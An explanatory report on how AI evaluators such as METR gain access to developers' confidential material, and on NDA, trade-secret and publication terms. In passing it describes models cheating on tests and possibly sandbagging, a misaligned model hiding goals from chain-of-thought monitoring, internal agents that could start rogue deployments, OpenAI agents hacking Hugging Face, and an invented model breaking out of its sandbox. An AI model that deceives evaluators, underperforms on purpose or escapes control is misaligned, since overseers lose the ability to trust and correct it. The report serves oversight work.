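# Who may receive frontier AI developers' confidential information: evaluators, researchers, officials and journalists

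## What AI developers keep confidential and how it reaches outsiders

Frontier AI developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They hold most of the evidence about what those models can do and how they go wrong. Much of it is non-public information, meaning anything about a model or a company that the developer has not published. This includes unreleased models, internal documents, logs and what their staff know.

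Several kinds of outsiders want this information. Evaluators are outside organisations that test a developer's models or examine its safety practices, by agreement with the developer or under a law. Independent researchers want to study the systems, officials have to decide whether to intervene, and journalists want to inform the public. All of them start with little information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the public and policymakers have limited knowledge of how companies develop, safeguard, evaluate and deploy most advanced models, especially models that a company uses only internally. It also accepts that some secrecy is necessary to protect trade secrets and intellectual property.

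Much of the recent evidence on the value of access comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, California. From August to October 2026, METR used internal data and staff interviews to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, appeared on 5 November 2026.

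### What developers hold back, and why

Unreleased models show how far a developer has moved past what the public can use. METR's assessment drew on three recent ones at Anthropic, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training runs ended between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic had already published an estimate, in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, that its progress had sped up 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR counted the unreleased models as well and arrived at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The published figure was close to METR's, but readers outside the company could not have known that.

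In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed at why Anthropic had not released Model 2, which scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for the company's researchers, against 50.3% for its Mythos 5. He suggested that Model 2 might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors. Even the existence of a test can be sensitive. In a February post on confidentiality, METR (2026) placed unreleased models in its most restricted category, along with evaluation timelines and the developer's name.

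Companies add protections to released models, such as filters that block answers about biological weapons, so a test of the public version measures the model and its protections together. To find out what the model would do for someone who got past the filters, a tester needs a version without them. That version is dangerous because anyone who obtains it can ask for the blocked content. In a limited exchange in summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models, according to OpenAI. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*.

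A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before its answer or action. An outsider who reads it may discover that a model cheated on a test or did badly on purpose. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning. The review found many cases of cheating and helped METR determine that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The reasoning also has commercial value because a rival can train its own model to imitate it. METR's published report on GPT-5 omitted some longer extracts of the reasoning. Lucas Sato of METR listed these among the report's redactions and wrote that none of the redactions affected the conclusions.

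Such access was still unusual some months later. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper on third-party assessment, says that evaluators "rarely — if ever" received chains of thought, training data, model internals or even basic training documentation. The GPT-5 evaluation suggests that evaluators do occasionally receive some of this material.

Training and compute details cover a model's architecture and the data, methods and processing power used to train it. They help an outsider work out why a model behaves as it does and how soon a stronger one will follow. METR, for instance, could state with confidence that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. It estimated, with a great deal of uncertainty, that the use of AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, a calculation nobody could do from published figures.

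Competition is the most obvious reason for confidentiality. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material, and adds that other material could be useful to malicious actors. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave a further reason in a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's AI development would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster, and so worsen the risks that METR worries about. The argument is coherent, but it supports the same secrecy as Anthropic's commercial interest does, and readers cannot tell which of the two reasons explains a given redaction. In this case, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR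 found most informative.

Internal risk assessments are a developer's own written judgments of how dangerous its models are and whether its protections suffice. Outsiders who read them can check whether the reasoning supports a reassuring conclusion. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR later read a private version of the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

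Such documents collect most of the other secrets in one place, which is reason enough to guard them. A company may also fear that staff will write less frankly for a public audience. In an earlier pilot, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by its models, along with a draft critique of the report by one of its own teams. Even within the company, Anthropic's policy as of 2025 was to give staff with ordinary clearance only summaries of its capability and safeguards reports, without the highly sensitive parts, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

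Incident logs record what happened when something went wrong. METR proposes investigating incidents using the transcripts, interviews with employees and a study of the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An investigator can use that material to judge whether a failure was isolated. But a log may describe a security hole that is still open, name third parties, or become evidence in a lawsuit.

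The public usually gets the company's summary instead. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential for sending requests to its models. The models they used included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, which they could access for about two weeks without the filters that block biological content. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted that the same report corrected an earlier safety report, which companies seldom do.

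Developers also keep customer data and legal advice confidential. Records of what customers typed would show how people use and misuse a model in practice, but privacy law and the company's promises to its customers restrict sharing them. A lawyer's memo would show what the company believed about its own liability. Legal privilege, which keeps a client's communications with its lawyer confidential even from a court, protects such a memo, but a company that shows it to outsiders may lose the protection. METR's staff at Anthropic have had access close to an employee's since October 2026, but even they cannot see customer data, legal advice or model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

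Some of these exclusions barely hinder an evaluator. The hard cases involve training, compute and internal results, because a company's most valuable property can also be the evidence an evaluator needs to judge a risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

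### Permission, compulsion and unauthorised disclosure

Most outsiders who have seen non-public information got it because the developer let them. The company chooses the recipient, the material and the terms, and it can decline. In September 2026 Anthropic did not submit its latest model for testing by a leading British AI safety institute. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described fears in Britain that Washington alone would review frontier AI. On the day of that report, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to a different institute, which had reviewed incidents at OpenAI.

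Developers began formally permitting outside testing in 2024. The year before, seven major AI companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House to share information on managing risks, according to SC Media. On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced separate memorandums of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each set a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. That November, the institute published its first evaluation, conducted jointly with its British counterpart. The model they tested, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 90% of non-expert cyber tasks and 36% of apprentice-level ones. Anthropic had already worked with the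 British institute before releasing the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. NIST and OpenAI later worked together and found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenAI's agent systems, CyberScoop reported.

The second route is compulsion. A court, or an agency with the necessary power, can order a company to produce documents. A statute can also require the company to report certain events without being asked, as California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act do for some serious incidents. The company doesn't choose the recipient, which is normally an official body, and the public may never see the information. According to Tom's Guide, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, has opened an industry-wide probe of AI developers. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily committed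 to admitting outside evaluators.

Finally, an employee or contractor may disclose information without the company's permission, at the risk of dismissal or a lawsuit. Companies have tried to limit such disclosures. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. OpenAI also drew criticism in May 2024 for requiring departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company, in order to keep equity they had already earned. Some statutes now protect insiders who disclose information to particular recipients.

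An invented case shows how much depends on the route by which information reaches outsiders. Suppose a developer called Northfield is testing a model in a sealed environment, and the model breaks out and enters a medical supplier's servers. Northfield writes an internal report containing a timeline, transcripts with the chain of thought, a description of the flaw in the test environment, an account of the training that may have caused the behaviour, customer records that the model opened, and a memo from Northfield's lawyers. The permitted recipients, those whom a contract or law allows to receive particular information, differ as follows.

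| Route | Permitted recipient | What the recipient is likely to get | What may travel further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northfield gives permission | An evaluator that Northfield has chosen | Timeline and transcripts, perhaps the training account; no customer records or legal memo | What the contract allows, after any redactions |
| The law compels Northfield | The agency or court with power to demand the report | Whatever the demand covers, normally without the legal memo | What the rules on that body's records allow |
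| An engineer discloses it without permission | Nobody, as far as Northfield is concerned; the law may protect disclosure to certain officials or to the engineer's own lawyer | Whatever the engineer can see and copy | Depends on the recipient and on how the engineer obtained the material |

No row lists journalists as regular recipients. Northfield could brief a reporter, or a court file could become public, but a reporter who has the full report most likely got it from the engineer. The engineer will usually have less legal protection than if the same pages had gone to a regulator. The evaluator cannot forward its copy to an agency unless the contract allows it, even if it thinks the agency should have the report.

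### Non-disclosure agreements and trade secrets

Two bodies of law mainly determine what happens to the Northfield report once it leaves the company. The first is contract law. A non-disclosure agreement is a contract that forbids the recipient of information from passing it on except as the contract allows. Certain contracts between AI developers and evaluators can bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, according to a contract seen by Reuters and described by The Indian Express. Such an agreement binds only those who signed it, so if the evaluator leaked the Northfield report to a newspaper, Northfield could sue the evaluator for breach of contract but could not bring that claim against the newspaper.

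A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The definition in the U.S. Code covers financial, business, scientific and technical information in almost any form, including methods, designs and program code. Facts that an employee has only memorised can also qualify under *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. EU and UK law use much the same test.

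Under this test, the account of the training in Northfield's report probably qualifies as a trade secret, because a competitor could use it. The mere fact that the model broke into a supplier's servers is harder to fit within the test. Disclosing it would embarrass Northfield and might drive customers away, but it would not teach a rival any technique. Developers may well call the whole document confidential, and they can do so under a contract, but that doesn't make all of it a trade secret.

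Trade-secret law prohibits misappropriation, which is the unauthorised acquisition, use or disclosure of a secret obtained by improper means. vLex's *§ 5.01 Introduction*, a chapter of a legal treatise, explains that people may work the secret out by lawful methods such as reverse engineering. Under the federal statute, a person who has signed nothing can still be liable for disclosing a trade secret if they knew, or had reason to know, that it came to them through someone who owed the owner a duty of secrecy. This could apply to the newspaper with the Northfield report, though press law may still protect publication.

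Contract and trade-secret law also depend on each other. An owner who shares a secret with outsiders without binding them to confidentiality will struggle to show that it took reasonable steps to protect the secret. A non-disclosure agreement therefore restrains the person who signs it and also helps preserve the developer's trade-secret claim against everyone else.

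## How much an appointed evaluator is allowed to see

After an evaluator signs a non-disclosure agreement, the developer still has to decide how much to show it. Some evaluators get only the product that any customer can use, while a few people now have a company laptop and a desk in the developer's office. Between these extremes, developers have let evaluators test unreleased models and models with the safeguards removed, read internal documents, and interview staff. Each increase in access lets an evaluator check claims it would otherwise have to take on trust.

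In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Doubling matters because Anthropic has set it as a threshold. By the time AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, the company plans to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development and to have made its AI much harder to steal, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors.) How well an evaluator can check the August claim depends on the kind of access they have.

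| What the evaluator gets | Claims it can check | Claims it still has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to a released model | What the product can do and which requests it refuses | Anything about unreleased models or the company's internal practices |
| Tests of an unreleased model | How capable and how safe a model is before customers get it | Whether the company has stronger models, and how its staff use them |
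| A version without safeguards, with raw chains of thought | What the model would do for someone who got past the filters; whether it cheated or held back in a test | How the company trained the model and how well it monitors its own AI |
| Internal documents and staff interviews | Whether the company's evidence supports its published conclusion | Whether the company left out material that the evaluator did not know to request |
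| Employee-like access | Whether the company works in the way its documents describe | Anything in the categories that stay closed, and what other developers are doing |

### Testing the models

Anyone who can use a company's released models can score them on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, and plot the scores against time. If the line gets steeper, progress has sped up. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried this kind of check with public data after METR published its November findings on Anthropic. He expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it, according to Rodriguez.

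The philosopher Toby Ord was less persuaded by the scores METR published. Anthropic's Mythos came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Ord argued that, allowing for that jump, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there was a single step up at Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out.

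An outsider can also read the figures the company chooses to publish. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index grades its AI research work from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a human supervises. Claude had reached that level for 26% of the work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work involved AI at least as a collaborator, but Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The figures show that AI's role is growing but not how much faster the research goes as a result, and nobody outside the company can recalculate them. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI-generated work is risky.

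Tests of unreleased models provide more recent evidence. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release and published summaries in June and September 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. For the acceleration claim, each test adds one data point to the end of the trend line, slightly earlier than the public could have added it.

But developers usually arrange these tests for models they are about to sell. The Indian Express reported that unreleased models were behind most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, so testing Opus 5.5 could not have revealed how strong those models were. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release is an inadequate framework for managing AI risk because models can be dangerous before public deployment.

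Raw chains of thought and versions without safeguards also help evaluators assess acceleration, because they help show what a model can do. If a model hid its abilities on research tasks, the company would underestimate how fast its AI was improving. Anthropic argued in 2025 that a model would have few strategic reasons to do this. METR disagreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), arguing that a misaligned model, one with goals its developer did not intend, might have reason to mislead researchers about long-term trends while it waited for a better opportunity.

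In the same review, METR explained that reading a model's chain of thought may not reveal a hidden goal, because the model might pursue the goal without writing it down, particularly if training had put pressure on what it wrote there. METR therefore asked Anthropic how much of this pressure there had been. An evaluator can't learn this by testing the model, however good its access is.

The set-up of a test also matters. Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes. METR thought it plausible that the model could reliably do hour-long software tasks with very expensive supporting software, for example by running the model 1,000 times and taking the most common answer. METR didn't think this possibility changed the conclusion about risk, because the method would be costly and impractical.

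Even a perfect test of the model would leave most of the acceleration claim unchecked, because a company's research speed depends on how its staff use the models, how much computing power they have, and what ideas they come up with. An evaluator therefore needs information about the company as well as the model.

### METR's pilot with four developers

METR tried to get both from four developers at once in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March.

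Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models at the time, including their raw chains of thought. Each also shared a wide range of non-public information on what those models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress. METR combined this with its own evaluations of public models and with published material.

METR first prepared a private report for each of the four companies. Each company then approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. METR sent them a draft one week before publication to notify them, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

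METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but it did not think the agents could make them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected that to change substantially in the following months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

METR acknowledged that any company could have withdrawn without public notice at any time before approving the disclosure of its information, so readers can't be sure that every company that started also finished. The companies could also redact or anonymise their non-public information. METR mentioned redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting details that supported key claims were removed without a note.

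METR also wrote that it relies on good working relationships with companies, and that this affected its judgment calls. In some cases it held back unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. METR still stands by its conclusions.

METR received information about the pace of progress at four leading developers, which would be very useful for finding out whether one of them had accelerated more than the others. The public report was not designed to answer that question, and METR's reluctance to compare the companies makes it harder for readers to answer it themselves.

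Still, the pilot had an advantage over testing before release. METR assessed companies at a set time, regardless of their release plans, so the pilot's scope included powerful models kept for internal use.

### Internal documents and staff interviews

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports go further into the reasoning of a single company. The 2025 sabotage review examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 taking autonomous actions that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, the internal critique of it, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 had not crossed one of its internal autonomy thresholds.

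METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that it expected its assessment to depend on, and asked the company to confirm them. It followed up in writing and in calls with staff, asking, for example, how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, how much the effective computing power used had increased for each model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

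The exchange changed both METR's review and Anthropic's public report. An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three and nine, some of them new. Anthropic had addressed some of METR's points and, on METR's recommendation, had added details to the public report about the difference between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. METR agreed that the risk was low.

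An evaluator with this kind of access can see much more than a reader of the published report, but still relies heavily on the company's answers. A signed checklist is useful because a false answer would be a clear lie, which is riskier for a company than a vague omission, but it doesn't let the evaluator look for itself. The public can't inspect the answers in this case because METR couldn't publish them.

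In May 2026, METR applied the method to automated research. Anthropic's February risk report had argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any domain was very low. Anthropic gave METR additional non-public material for the review. METR also used what it had received for METR (2026), its March review of a separate report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists that earlier evidence: a version of the sabotage report with five passages that the public version omitted, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

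METR found the case inadequate. It objected to the staff survey's small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed it. METR also pointed out that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. One answer can matter in a small survey, and a reader who saw only a summary would have trouble spotting the mistake.

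The most relevant objection here is METR's, that Anthropic's overall argument overlooked the possibility that AI might substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it. Evidence that AI isn't yet doing a company's research alone doesn't establish that the pace of research is unchanged, because staff could be using AI to work twice as fast.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, although it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. METR's own evaluations indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research and development in key domains, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of them. METR therefore used the company's material to judge the argument, and tests and public evidence to judge the conclusion. Anthropic planned to revise its report after the criticism. METR published reviews of both the original and the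 expected revision, and advised people to read its review of the original.

The next risk report, in August, let METR work with two very different amounts of access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among its changes and has a long section on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that section for METR using only the internal version of the report. They described their review as relatively lightweight and expected METR's later work to be done on different terms. With the report alone, reviewers can find gaps in the reasoning, but they can't easily discover that a figure is wrong or that the company has left out an inconvenient result.

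The company largely decided whether an outsider could review the report at all. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the company's directors, had the authority to request an external review. It had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote about the report, and he thought it should next time.

METR had far more information for the section on automated research. Its staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The company shared measurements of pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and of reinforcement learning, in which it is rewarded for good results. It also shared how much computing power each area of training used, benchmark results for internal models, its own analyses of acceleration, and forecasts for future models. METR called the access unprecedented. Anthropic began the process earlier in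 the year, before it committed to embedded evaluators. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described the process and that commitment as separate in a public statement carried by ETV Bharat.

With this material, METR could check the risk report's August claim, that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2", against Anthropic's private numbers. According to Rodriguez, the result was 1.97. The published statement was accurate, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5. Someone deciding whether the company should already be tightening its security would want to know the actual figure. The result also fits METR's judgment, in its November review, that the mid-July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold.

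These figures use different baselines. In Benzinga's account, Anthropic compared its research speed with what the speed would be without AI. METR's main estimate compares Anthropic's recent progress with its past progress, and factors other than AI may have contributed to the difference. If progress doubled and AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, as METR estimated, then on the simplest reading AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast, which is still below two. But METR's range for the overall speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times, so the calculation is far too imprecise to settle which side of the threshold Anthropic was on.

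Staff interviews provided some evidence about what caused the acceleration. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Progress had only doubled, which suggests that such answers shouldn't be read literally, and METR itself had criticised Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey in May. The answers are more useful when considered alongside the timing of the acceleration, which appeared to begin around October 2025, roughly when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Researchers also described early signs of the model doing major research in several parts of training.

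Ord's objection applies to the benchmark scores. According to Rodriguez, Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that those scores were only the part of the evidence that Anthropic had not redacted, and were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR said the redacted evidence made it take the finding more seriously. METR may well be right, but an outsider can't check.

People with access to the evidence still disagreed about it. METR's team had some internal disagreements and uncertainty, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Mowshowitz notes that Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy, thought the company had already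 crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock market launch that it has crossed its threshold, based on the current pace and what it expects from its next models.

### Employee-like access

METR's 11 weeks of work at Anthropic still depended on the company to provide the data. An evaluator working this way can ask only for things it knows or suspects exist, whereas someone working inside the company can come across things that nobody thought to mention.

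Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged AI companies in his 12 September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. He proposed three steps, which were embedded evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Embedded evaluators have staff who work inside a developer with access close to that of an employee. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on its own, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would match the commitment, as the news agency ANI reported that month.

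Anthropic announced its arrangements on 15 October. It is developing three tiers of access, according to a Reuters story that NDTV carried. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and stronger publication rights afterwards.

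SecureBio's position resembles METR's in its earlier work. An expert in biological weapons can tell whether Anthropic's argument in that chapter is sound and whether the tests it relies on are good. The assignment wouldn't help SecureBio judge whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic has not asked SecureBio to judge that.

Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Reuters named no organisation in that tier. It reported that Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, was working with Anthropic as an evaluator, and that Anthropic was in talks with others, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers. Faculty's work will cover model evaluations, adversarial testing (trying to make a model fail) and assessments of whether models behave as intended. Anthropic said its partnerships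 other than METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier. Six of its employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. Anthropic is encouraging its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. The company compared the arrangement to banking supervision, where regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. METR's publication rights are similar to those in the middle tier.

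The comparison with risk assessment teams matters because, at least in 2025, ordinary staff saw only summaries of some internal safety reports. An evaluator with an ordinary engineer's access might have seen less of the relevant material than METR did in its document reviews.

Working inside Anthropic should let METR's staff check the acceleration claim in several new ways. They could take a sample of the tasks that Anthropic counts as led by Claude and judge how much a human contributed. They could question researchers who had not been selected for an interview. They could also notice a change in the pace of work before anyone wrote a report about it. METR has not yet published an assessment under the new arrangement, so it is unclear how well these checks would work in practice.

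The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. An employee may be reluctant to contradict the company's published position if a manager is listening. Informal conversations between evaluators and staff would help, although employees might still be careful around someone whose job is to publish findings about their employer.

METR's access to customer data, legal advice and model architecture may be less restricted than NDTV suggests by calling them off limits. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes the three areas as subjects for redaction, and mentions only "certain" details of architecture. The difference matters because METR's staff can still take material into account in their conclusions if they are allowed to see it but not publish it. If they aren't allowed to see it,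 they can only say that it was missing.

If the stricter description is right, missing customer data would barely affect an inquiry into research speed, though it would make it harder to check a claim about how often people misuse Claude. Missing information about architecture would be more serious, because if Anthropic had found a much better design for its models, progress would speed up for a reason that might have little to do with AI assistance. Rodriguez reports that METR judged from other evidence that a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. Access to the designs would have let METR check this more directly.

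A team at one company also can't establish whether the rest of the industry is accelerating. Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when measured against other companies' models than against its own past. METR thought Anthropic might have been catching up, or that its models might have been less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. To find out which, METR would need comparable access at other companies.

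Outside evaluators have had deep access to individual internal systems for short periods. In exercises to test the systems that monitor internal AI agents, a METR staff member spent three weeks working on a subset of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems, and published the results in March 2026. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had three weeks with OpenAI's internal misalignment monitoring, according to METR, which published that work on 22 October. This access can help show whether the monitoring works, but three weeks with a monitoring system isn't enough to tell how fast a company's research is moving.

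OpenAI has promised a longer-term arrangement. In a statement on 9 October, it said it was "actively finalizing contracts with third-party safety assessors" and would announce details in the coming weeks. It also said it was committed to embedding external assessors, Financial Express reported. The statement did not name the assessors or describe what they would be allowed to see, so readers could not tell from it whether the assessors could check a claim about acceleration.

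Google and Meta have shown that they can share internal models and raw chains of thought with an outsider by doing so in METR's pilot. METR's *Featured Research* lists Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that have worked with METR on pilot risk assessments. It says xAI provided access and tokens, the units of text in which companies measure use of their models. That is enough to test xAI's models, but it isn't access to the company's documents or staff. Google, Meta and xAI have also signed a White House agreement to conduct independent evaluations, according to UA.News. An independent evaluation could range from running a benchmark on a released model to having six people work in the developer's offices.

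## Who controls what evaluators publish

An evaluator that tests only what any customer can use does not need the developer's permission to publish. METR labels three of its assessments, all of Chinese models, as done without company involvement. The rest were partnerships, in which the company usually supplied something METR could not have obtained on its own. Companies that provide such help normally want some control over what the evaluator writes.

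At first, developers had complete control over what evaluators published. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements that gave it no right to share its findings outside the companies, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. METR doesn't count that work as an audit. By May 2026, METR could publish its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on Anthropic's private material and called the company's argument inadequate. A handful of contract terms now determine how much bad news an evaluator can publish.

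### How contract terms change a finding

To see what these terms do, suppose Northfield, the invented developer whose model broke into a medical supplier's servers, lets an evaluator read its incident report and interview its staff. The evaluator's draft contains this passage: "Northfield's staff knew in March that a training method called ladder training was teaching the model to get round access controls. They kept using it because it made the model 20% better at coding." The passage is embarrassing for Northfield and contains facts a rival would want.

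Publication approval is a developer's contractual right to decide whether an evaluator's report may appear. If the developer refuses, the public doesn't learn what the evaluator found, and may not learn that an evaluation took place. The developer can also suppress a single finding by offering to approve the report if the evaluator removes the passage describing it. An evaluator with forty other useful pages might well agree.

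Advance review for comment lets the developer read the draft and respond, but the evaluator decides what to change. Northfield might produce emails proving that the first warning came in April, and the evaluator would correct the date. Northfield might also ask the evaluator to replace "knew" with "had some early indications". An evaluator hoping to be invited back could be tempted to accept that change too.

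METR's pilot with four developers used this kind of advance review. Anthropic could edit as well as review METR's summary of its tests on Claude Opus 5.5, and METR approved the final version, according to Tom's Guide.

Redaction is the removal of specific passages from a report that is otherwise published. Its effect depends on which categories of information the contract lets the developer redact. If Northfield may redact only the details of training methods, readers will still see the damaging part: "Northfield's staff knew in April that a training method [name redacted] was teaching the model to get round access controls. They kept using it because it made the model better at coding [figure redacted]." If Northfield may redact "commercially sensitive information", it can remove the whole passage by arguing that publication would drive away customers.

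The evaluator also needs the right to disclose that its report was redacted. Otherwise the report would go straight from the break-in to Northfield's repairs, and readers might assume that nobody had seen the problem coming. This right would let the evaluator note that Northfield removed information important to the evaluator's conclusion about the cause.

If the evaluator can dispute the redaction publicly, it can say that the passage fell outside the agreed categories, or that readers would judge Northfield more harshly if they saw it. Reporters and legislators would then know what to ask about. But Northfield can reply that the passage was sensitive, and the evaluator can't quote it to prove otherwise.

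### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. On 28 July, METR published proposals for how independent researchers could investigate such incidents and share their findings. It wanted them to ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. They would need to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts and interview staff. METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

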